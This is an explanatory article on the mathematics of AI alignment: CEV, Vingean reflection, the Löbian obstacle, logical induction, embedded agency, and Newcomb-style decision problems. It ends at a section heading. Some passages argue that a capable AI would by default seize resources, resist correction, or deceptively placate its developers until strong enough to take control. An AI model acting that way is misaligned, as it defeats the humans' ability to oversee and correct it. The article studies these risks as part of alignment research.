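# Is the mathematics of safe AI and of preference aggregation tractable? The open problems and the research agendas

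## The argument that safe AI needs new mathematics

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what the people it serves intend or value. Most people who do this work train a system, test it, and train it again where it misbehaves. Since the early 2000s, a smaller group has argued that this will not be enough for systems far more capable than their designers, and that researchers must first solve a set of formal problems. These include how a system can trust its own reasoning or that of a smarter successor, how it should treat mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and what makes a decision good. They also include how people can keep the ability to correct the system, and how it can learn what they value. The search for mathematical answers to these problems is called agent foundations, where an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes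 rather than others.

Another problem is that an AI system may serve many people who disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision or ranking, is much older than AI. Some of its best-known results, including Arrow's theorem, are proofs that no method has every desirable property.

Whether this mathematics is tractable depends partly on the meaning of "tractable", which the list of problems uses in a quite modest sense.

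### From Friendly AI to the 2014 agenda

The programme developed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and coined the term "Friendly AI" for a superintelligent system that would be safe and good for people. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided the designers' job into three tasks, which were to keep a system's goal fixed while the system rewrote its own code, to choose something good for it to do, and to find a framework for the goal that would not wipe out humanity by accident. Yudkowsky called the third task the hard part. For example, a system trained to make people smile might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

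Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was his answer to what the system should do. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. CEV extends this reasoning from one missing fact to all the facts people lack, and from Fred to all humanity. Under CEV, the system should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together, then act where those wishes agree.

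CEV is hard to turn into something a computer can calculate. Yudkowsky proposed to track how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is ("spread"), how far it contradicts itself ("muddle") and how hard it would be to explain to the person today ("distance"). A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%, unlike in a simple majority vote. But he gave no formula for the weighing, described the three quantities as ad hoc, and acknowledged that the problems he was still working on "may be impossible or ill-defined". The technical side, he wrote, "is hard and requires, like, actual math and stuff". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry in an online reference work on alignment, treats CEV as a goal only for designers who are extremely confident that they can align a system on complicated targets.

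In 2004 he thought that keeping an AI's goal fixed while it modified itself was "relatively straightforward" in theory, but ten years later MIRI's own list of open problems included closely related ones.

In December 2014, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out six research topics and claimed that, where mistakes can cost lives, "it is crucial that the theory come first". The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), asked only that "certain theoretical insights come first". MIRI explained in a 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) that it had changed the title to distinguish this agenda from a second one it was starting, on machine-learning systems.

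### Why testing might not be enough

The argument begins with the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A highly capable system would therefore, by default, have reason to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to stop or alter it. So its designers need grounds for confidence that it is safe before they deploy it, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that no amount of testing can provide them.

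Their example is an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. If they had run the algorithm in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant, it would not have found that solution, and nobody would have learned that it was possible. A system at or above human level might find plans that the tests don't cover and the designers haven't imagined, and the first failure could be a catastrophe.

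Soares and Fallenstein say that justified confidence in a system requires both an exact statement of the problem it should solve and an explanation of why that particular system can be expected to solve it. The explanation has to wait until there is a system to explain, but they argue that the problem statement is theory that people can work on now.

Chess shows what such a statement looks like. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe wrongly argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas a chess position doesn't determine the next move or the opponent's reply. Claude Shannon described the missing idea in 1950. A program could list every legal move from the current position, then every reply to each, and so on until every line of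 play ends. It would mark each ending as a win, a loss or a draw, then work backwards, assuming at each position that the player to move picks the best branch. The result would be perfect play. No computer can build this whole tree of moves, but every practical shortcut is an attempt to approximate its answer, and a programmer who knows about the tree can explain what a shortcut is for.

The analogy is good evidence that a precise statement of the problem helps, but weaker evidence that such a statement must come first or is available. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed result, and nobody has an equivalent for a machine acting in the open world. It also took 47 years from Shannon's paper until a computer beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many cases application has come before theory, but they argue that it would be bad for this to happen with superintelligence.

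### The ideas the problems rest on

Shannon's procedure works backwards from wins and losses. A general agent needs a finer scale, and the standard one is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a better outcome has a higher number. When an action might lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their numbers, weighted by how likely each is:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

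An agent that maximises expected utility prefers a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of one worth 0 to a certain outcome worth 8, because the gamble has an expected utility of 9. The agent need not represent these numbers internally. Yudkowsky pointed out on a mailing list that the original motivation for expected utility was that it can summarise any set of decisions that obeys certain consistency axioms.

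The formula tells an ideal agent to compute the sum for each action and take the action with the highest. Soares and Fallenstein object that it does not define the difficult parts, namely which possible worlds the sum ranges over and what $P(o \mid a)$ means for an action that the agent, being a fixed program, will never take.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff partly answered the question of which possible worlds a predictor should consider, using Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can. Solomonoff's ideal predictor treats every Turing machine as a candidate for the process behind its observations, gives simpler machines more weight, and drops those that predict wrongly. The method assumes that the predictor is outside the world it observes, so it does not carry over to a real AI system, which is a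 physical part of its world.

Other problems on the list come from logic. A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. Proof is the strongest kind of assurance, so ideally a system would prove its planned successor safe before building it. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that reasons by such a system therefore cannot prove its own reasoning sound, so it cannot establish that a successor's reasoning is sound just by showing that the successor reasons the same way.

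### The problems

Soares and Fallenstein state fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. The names are theirs.

| Topic | Problem | The question in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? |
| Realistic world-models | Ontology identification | If the goal is about diamonds, what in the agent's model of the world counts as a diamond? |
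| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals | What would happen if an agent took an action that it will not in fact take? |
| Decision theory | Logical counterfactuals | If an algorithm gave a different output, what would its copies and near-copies do? |
| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited time give sensible probabilities to statements it cannot yet prove or refute? |
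| Logical uncertainty | Logical priors | What probabilities should that reasoner start from? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection | How can an agent judge a smarter successor whose actions it cannot work out in advance? |
| Vingean reflection | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust a system that reasons as it does, without paradox? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility | What kind of reasoning lets an agent treat itself as unfinished and possibly flawed? |
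| Error tolerance | Utility indifference | Can an agent change goals on demand without any incentive to cause or prevent the change? |
| Error tolerance | Domesticity | How can designers safely get an agent to have little effect on the world? |
| Value specification | Multi-level world-models | How can a system build, from raw observations, a model in which it can locate what people care about? |
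| Value specification | Ambiguity identification | How can a system detect what its training examples leave open? |
| Value specification | Operator modelling | How can a system model the people it serves, as part of the world, and read off their preferences? |
| Value specification | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? |

These problems do not include how to combine the preferences of many people. Soares and Fallenstein use a footnote and a paragraph on ethics to raise the question of whose values should count, but mostly leave it to philosophy.

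They chose the problems by four criteria. Two were that a problem had to be tractable and that other people were not already likely to solve it. The second criterion ruled out program verification (checking software by formal proof), which they consider crucial but which already had an active research community.

It also had to be focused, meaning useful for building aligned systems in particular and not just intelligent ones. This is the criterion the list meets least obviously. Decision theory and logical uncertainty look to many readers like general AI research, and Soares and Fallenstein admit that progress there could help anyone build a more capable machine. They expect it to help alignment much more, and again rely mainly on the chess example to argue that trustworthy shortcuts are easier to design once one knows what they approximate.

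Finally, the work had to be unsafe to hand over to machines. Designers can leave computer vision to an early AI system, because a system with almost any goal has reason to see better, but they cannot leave corrigibility to a system that has reason to manipulate them. A second reason not to hand work over applies whatever the machine's motives. Soares and Fallenstein think that designers could ask a capable system for better approximations to Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Without probability theory, they could only ask it for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would hardly know how to interpret the answer.

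### Four meanings of "tractable"

People who argue about whether this mathematics is tractable are often arguing about different things.

"Tractable" sometimes means that a problem is well defined, as perfect play in chess is. Domesticity, the goal of limiting an agent's effects on the world, is not well defined. An agent's memory chips are physical objects, so it must have some effect on the physical world, and nobody has said exactly which effects should count.

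"Tractable" sometimes means that researchers can make progress on a problem now. The problem of logical priors is tractable in this sense. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable prior in 2013, and the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computation can approximate it. Their result left the problem open but helped people understand it better.

In computer science, a problem is tractable if a computer can solve it efficiently, in a time that doesn't grow too quickly as the problem gets larger. Searching the full game tree of chess is well defined but not tractable. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is one example. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists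 expect that none exists. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the question of whether a given program will ever stop is undecidable. Both terms describe the worst case, and many individual instances are still easy, such as programs that obviously stop and round trips that are simple to plan.

The last meaning of "tractable" is that someone can solve the problem in time for the solution to be useful. Soares and Fallenstein imagine that, in a few decades, the world urgently needs a mature theory of corrigibility but the field is no further along than it was in 2014.

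In MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called problems tractable if they "are concrete and admit immediate progress". They added that it was "less clear whether they can be fully solved", so steady progress on these problems does not show that anyone will finish. *MIRI's Approach*, a later essay from the institute, uses the same definition and shows that efficient computation mattered little in choosing the problems. MIRI looked for ones that would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with lots of computing power and very simple goals. A proof that some ideal method is NP-hard therefore does not refute the agenda.

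### The case for training and testing

The opposing premise is that developers can make practical systems safe by training and testing them, without any of these theories. People can accept this premise and still take the danger seriously. In the LessWrong discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could exist before capable machines. The reader argued that safety and capability "must co-evolve" and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

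Some arguments favor testing AI systems over working out the theory first. Developers can start before a superintelligence exists by testing systems with the abilities of a child, keeping the designs that behave well, and repeating the process as the systems grow stronger. They also learn about the machines that people are really building, while a theorist of ideal agents may spend years on difficulties that those machines never have. And a theory that ignores practical limits may not help at all until it is nearly complete.

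Soares and Fallenstein object to the proposal to test early. If a system's goals conflict with those of its developers, punishing it for grabbing control gives it a reason to placate them until it is strong enough to succeed. Good behaviour by the weaker version would then be poor evidence about the stronger one. The objection is serious, but it assumes that training produces systems that pursue goals in roughly the way the idealised agents do. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and the people who train and test systems are better placed to answer it than anyone working from the formula for expected utility.

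Soares and Fallenstein argue that a partial understanding of the obstacles is worth having even if fully satisfactory theories of decision and logical uncertainty turn out to be unobtainable. They cannot say in advance how much it is worth, and they defend the work as a prudent bet. MIRI did not rely on this work alone. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for advanced machine-learning systems, and many of these areas already interested the wider machine-learning community. Since 2023, MIRI has prioritized policy and public communication over technical research.

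## Reasoning about oneself and about smarter successors

### Approving a system one cannot predict

Engineers may create a superintelligent system indirectly, by building a less capable one that rewrites its own code or designs a successor. The outcome then depends on how well the first system judges the one it produces. Soares and Fallenstein think existing program verification methods could show that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They regard verifying an AI general that runs an entire war as a different problem altogether, because the general has far more room to invent strategies.

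A system that could work out everything its successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. A system building a smarter successor therefore has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and "Vingean reflection" is reasoning that respects it. *Vingean reflection*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games. This gave them good reason to believe that its moves would be aimed at winning and would be effective.

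It is hard to make this kind of belief exact. The expected-utility formula helps little, because to evaluate building a successor, the agent would have to work out everything the successor does. A formal proof can do better because it can show that every output of a program has some property without listing the outputs. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they consider proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

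### The Löbian obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with two parts. The suggester, which is clever but untrusted, proposes an action together with a formal proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as a safe default, such as doing nothing. The other part checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only true statements can see that this agent will do at least as well as the default.

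Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a new version that has the same design but a better suggester. To accept, the agent needs a proof that the new version will do at least as well as the agent's own default. It can try to reason as its designers did. The new version will either take the default action, which leaves nothing to prove, or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good. In the second case, the agent has to infer that the action is at least as good from the fact that its successor has proved it.

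Let $T$ be the formal system in which both versions write their proofs, and let $\Box\varphi$ stand for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The agent needs $T$ to prove

$$\Box \varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ of the relevant kind. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, limits when this is possible. For any formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

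where $T \vdash \varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. So $T$ can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it already proves.

The simplest case is a false statement such as $0 = 1$. "If $T$ proves that $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$" means that $T$ is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem $T$ can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent that accepted the principle for all statements could find a valid proof of safety for any successor.

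The general case also follows from Gödel's theorem. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But $T$ does not prove $\varphi$ exactly when "not $\varphi$" can be added to it without contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

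For the two-part agent this is a disaster either way. If it accepts the principle for statements of the form "this action is at least as good as the new default", it can prove every one of them, including those about terrible actions. If it rejects the principle, it cannot approve even a successor that differs from it by one obvious improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this second outcome the Löbian obstacle. (Löb's theorem also has a more cheerful use, which is to help programs that can read each other's code prove that they will cooperate, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended it to programs with limited memory and speed.)

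An agent that trusts its future reasoning too much can fail to act, and this can be shown without formal logic. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting does no harm. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory for its proofs avoids the paradox only because the Löbian obstacle stops it from justifying the delay, so a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

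The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. The machine cannot prove the consistency of another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms, so it cannot approve switching to one. It also has trouble proving that any action beats its default of carrying on as a Gödel machine. It cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case carrying on might lead it to accept a bogus proof that happens to recommend the best possible policy.

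### Partial ways around the obstacle

The simplest way around this problem is to let each successor use a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. $T_1$ adds to $T_0$ the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ adds the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because no system has to prove its own soundness. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, but after seven rewrites it reaches $T_0$ and cannot justify another. Each successor also has weaker axioms than the agent that built it, even though it is supposed to be an improvement.

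In 2013, Fallenstein found a more promising construction, an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements. Each system can prove that the next is trustworthy about claims of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(k, \ell)$", where a computer can check each instance. If the environment is computable, "up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world" is a suitable $\psi$. An agent can move along this sequence forever, but it gives up trust in claims that don't have this form, which may be acceptable. Fallenstein and Soares showed that "this action is at least as good as the default" can be written in this form when the agent discounts future rewards and can compute the expected reward at each time step.

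Another idea was to use probabilities in place of proofs. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. It can place each of these probabilities within an arbitrarily narrow interval with certainty, but it cannot determine the exact value. No computer could run the system, and although it avoids the Löbian obstacle, Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox still appears "in almost the same form as proof-based systems".

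Fallenstein and Soares concluded in 2014 that a fully satisfying solution remained an open problem. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on what is left to solve, is more optimistic. It names two constructions, "parametric polymorphism" and the "consistency waterfall", that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. Nobody considers them a complete solution, but according to the post, those dissatisfied with them have not said clearly enough what more they want. One possibility is an agent that can trust its own reasoning while viewing that reasoning as just another process in the world.

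### Agents that do not reason by proof

Present-day AI systems learn from data and don't check a proof before each action, so these problems could be artefacts of a model based on logic. Soares and Fallenstein reply that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over directly to early probabilistic logics. The button story also doesn't involve proofs and requires only that the agent trust its successor enough. They add that something like formal verification may be desirable for a machine's most dangerous decisions, as it is for autopilot software, even if the machine makes its other decisions differently.

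This reply is good evidence that replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove every problem of self-trust, but it is much weaker evidence about trained networks. The probabilistic logics model idealised reasoners with explicit beliefs about their own beliefs, whereas a network might improve its successors by trial and error without ever forming a general principle about when to believe them. That would avoid the paradoxes, but the designers would not get the assurance they wanted from a theory.

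Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to use this observation to show that certain properties of an agent "tile", meaning that an agent with those properties never wants to change them. Their agent follows updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies its own later behaviour.

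The proof needs many assumptions. The environment must not reward or punish the agent for how it computes its choices. A self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation, and may not set off further modifications. The agent must know its own decision rule, and its separate choices must not interfere with each other. The most demanding assumption is that the agent's estimate of how well it will choose later is at least as high as the value of the best choice available. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing exactly how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and admit that the assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

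*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes that assumption and finds that if the estimate can be too low by some small amount, the agent may prefer a self-modification by up to that amount. This preference would disappear only if the error shrank towards zero as the agent learned, and did so for all the available self-modifications together. Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as "mathematical sketches". There is now a tiling result for an idealised agent that uses probabilities, but the problem for a realistic one is still open.

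### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that estimates how good a future choice will be without computing the choice is uncertain about the result of a calculation. This is an example of logical uncertainty. Anyone who knows the definition of pi has all the information they need to find its millionth digit after the decimal point. But until they calculate it or look it up, a sensible probability that it is a 1 is about 10%.

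Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this state of mind. It requires that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. The millionth digit is a 1, and because this is a mathematical truth, it follows from any statement, including $1 + 1 = 2$. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of $1 + 1 = 2$. Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1950, when I. J. Good discussed it. It matters for any agent that has to predict what a program will do, or what its own plan implies, without time to work out the full answer.

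*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why a reasoner can't simply start with some probabilities and correct them whenever it finds a proof. No computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the reasoner starts without a single correct hypothesis. As it learns more mathematical facts, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling down.

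### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30% today, anyone may buy or sell its share for 30 cents. A slow process of deduction keeps producing theorems, which gradually settle what the shares are worth.

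Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. Suppose a calculation can give only one answer, and the reasoner prices both "the answer is 0" and "the answer is 1" at 80 cents. Before anyone has finished the calculation, a trader can sell one share of each for \$1.60, knowing it will have to pay out at most \$1. Or suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for larger and larger $n$. If the digits behave as if they were random, a trader that sells these shares makes an average of about 40 cents per share.

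A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound. "Possible" covers every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it using a strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time. (Polynomial time, the usual definition of "efficient", means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.) The classic argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, a "Dutch book", that is sure to lose money. Avoiding every Dutch book is far too strict a standard for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always win. Garrabrant and colleagues ask only for protection against bookmakers who use efficient strategies.

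The main result is that an algorithm can meet this criterion. It relies on the fact that for any single trader, there are prices at which the trader would not trade. For example, someone who buys a share when it costs less than 60 cents and sells it when it costs more will do nothing at exactly 60 cents. With many sentences, the trader's orders can depend on all the prices at once, but as long as the orders change smoothly with the prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm merges all the efficient traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them from a list each day and limiting how much each can lose. It then sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has almost nothing to gain. If any trader on the list could exploit these prices, the supertrader could too, so none of them can.

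Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted in a mathematical reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it has ten more. Its probabilities become fully consistent in the limit. It learns efficiently checkable patterns among mathematical truths, often long before it could prove the individual cases. For a late digit of pi, for example, it settles on a probability near 10% for each possible value. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, the algorithm does not settle on a probability of 0 or 1 for it.

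The logical induction algorithm also learns its own probabilities, which it expresses as prices, without paradox. For example, a sentence can be defined to be true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. Any firm answer would refute itself, so as $n$ grows, the algorithm's price for the sentence approaches 50 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably predict which side of 50 cents it will fall on. The algorithm also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. A formal system cannot fully have this kind of trust, and logical induction achieves it by accepting approximate beliefs and long-run guarantees.

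One missing property is becoming certain of a general statement, "for every $x$, $\psi(x)$", after seeing all of its instances. No computable method can have this property and also have consistent beliefs in the limit. Two other missing properties are efficiency and the ability to decide which questions are worth thinking about. The algorithm searches for prices by brute force and works on every question at once, whether or not a decision depends on it. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

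The guarantees are also asymptotic. The algorithm could give absurd answers for its first billion days and still satisfy the criterion, and the known bounds on how soon it improves are poor. This gives no guarantee to an agent that has to make one important decision next week. Demski and colleagues describe a related problem with updateless decision theory, which relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, because a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They suggest extra conditions that might fix this, but these are still conjectures.

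Logical uncertainty is much better understood than it was in 2014. Researchers have defined a precise standard for reasoning under it and proved that a program can meet that standard, which solves the problem for an idealised reasoner with no deadline. How a reasoner should use a fixed, small amount of computing time is still open.

### Learning about a world that contains the learner

A third line of work concerns the boundary between an agent and its world. In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, weighs all computable environments as Solomonoff's predictor does, and chooses actions with high expected reward across them. AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains an AIXI is not computable either. AIXI therefore never considers that its world might contain another agent like itself. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015),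 in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this "a pretty fundamental flaw".

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world, she can alter herself, and her own choices are among the facts she has to reason about. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant say they want to understand agents like Emmy equally well, and they divide the work into decision theory, models of the world that fit inside an agent, delegation to more capable successors, and keeping an agent's internal parts from working against it. Logical uncertainty falls under world models, and the Löbian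 obstacle falls under delegation.

Being smaller than the world already weakens the standard guarantees. If a Bayesian predictor starts by giving a hypothesis $h$ the probability $P(h)$, its total prediction loss in bits will exceed that of $h$ by at most

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{P(h)}.$$

For a hypothesis with a starting probability of one in a thousand, that is about ten bits over the whole of time. This bound holds even if every hypothesis is wrong. But when the truth is not on the list, the predictor's beliefs may keep oscillating forever, its estimate of an average may be arbitrarily bad, and it may get causes wrong. The known proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, assume that the truth is on the list. (Infra-Bayesianism, a later research programme, tries to obtain guarantees without this assumption.)

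The problem gets harder when an agent must also reason about other agents. If two programs playing rock-paper-scissors each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither will ever finish, because each simulation contains another. The grain-of-truth problem is to find starting beliefs for such players that give nonzero probability to what the others will actually do.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano devised, solve this problem in principle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Usually an oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult it. Those require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle. Suppose a program consults the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with a probability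 above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, in which case the rules allow either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can behave consistently for all such programs at once. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

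A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits this version with fixing AIXI's inability to do so, but notes that it still has unlimited computing power. It is therefore unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. It already knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it would gain little from a version of itself that thinks faster.

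Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain about its own way of choosing actions as well as about its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on predictions of what it will do afterwards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI has a model of itself but does not treat itself as part of the environment, so in that respect it is still Alexei. The paper also uses reflective oracles, and a variant called the reflective universal inductor, to solve the grain-of-truth problem for agents that include themselves in the world they predict. This is progress on self-reference, but the agents remain idealised, and solving the agenda's problem of naturalized induction requires more than consistent predictions.

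One open problem is how to determine which possible worlds contain the agent, and how the agent should weigh them. An agent made of circuits needs something to connect its observations to its theory of physics. Demski and Garrabrant discuss one proposal, a "bridging hypothesis" that links what the agent knows by introspection to a physical description of the universe. They aren't sure this is the right structure, and remark that it is certainly not how we imagine babies learning. Nobody has yet given this problem an agreed formal statement, so it is not tractable even in the sense of being well defined.

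## Choosing well when others can predict or copy the chooser

An agent that is part of the world it reasons about also has trouble comparing its options. It needs to work out what would happen if it took each of them, but a program that always gives the same output for the same input will take only one. If the program is going to turn left, its turning right is as impossible as a sum having a different answer, so the question "what would happen if it turned right?" has no clear meaning.

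The formula for expected utility does not help, because it uses $P(o \mid a)$, which is normally the probability of the action and the outcome together, divided by the probability of the action. An agent certain it won't take the action has to divide by zero. Soares and Fallenstein note that philosophers have studied decisions since Pascal, but that no existing method always identifies the best action for an agent embedded in its environment. The main methods agree in ordinary situations but disagree when something else in the world predicts or copies the agent's choice.

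### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and contains \$1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time puts the million in box B only if she predicts that the agent will take only box B.

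Given each choice, the expected winnings are

$$\text{box B only: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest conditional expectation, so an EDT agent takes only box B. Taking only box B has the higher expectation as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

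Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its action would bring about. Its choice cannot change what is already in box B. If the probability that the box is full is $p$, taking box B alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $p$ is, so a CDT agent does that. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so she leaves box B empty, and the agent usually ends up with \$1,000.

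Causal theorists accept that people who take one box get richer, but say that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. They support this with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An EDT agent that would enjoy smoking refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. This is silly, because refusing doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion, so a CDT agent smokes.

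Some defenders of EDT have an answer to the smoking case, but blackmail is harder for them. Suppose a perfect and honest predictor sends an agent a letter demanding \$1,000. The letter says she sends it only if either the agent's house is free of termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because once it has the letter, paying proves there are no termites. But the money has no effect on the termites, and anyone who can predict the agent this well can take its money by sending it carefully chosen good news.

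### Playing against a copy

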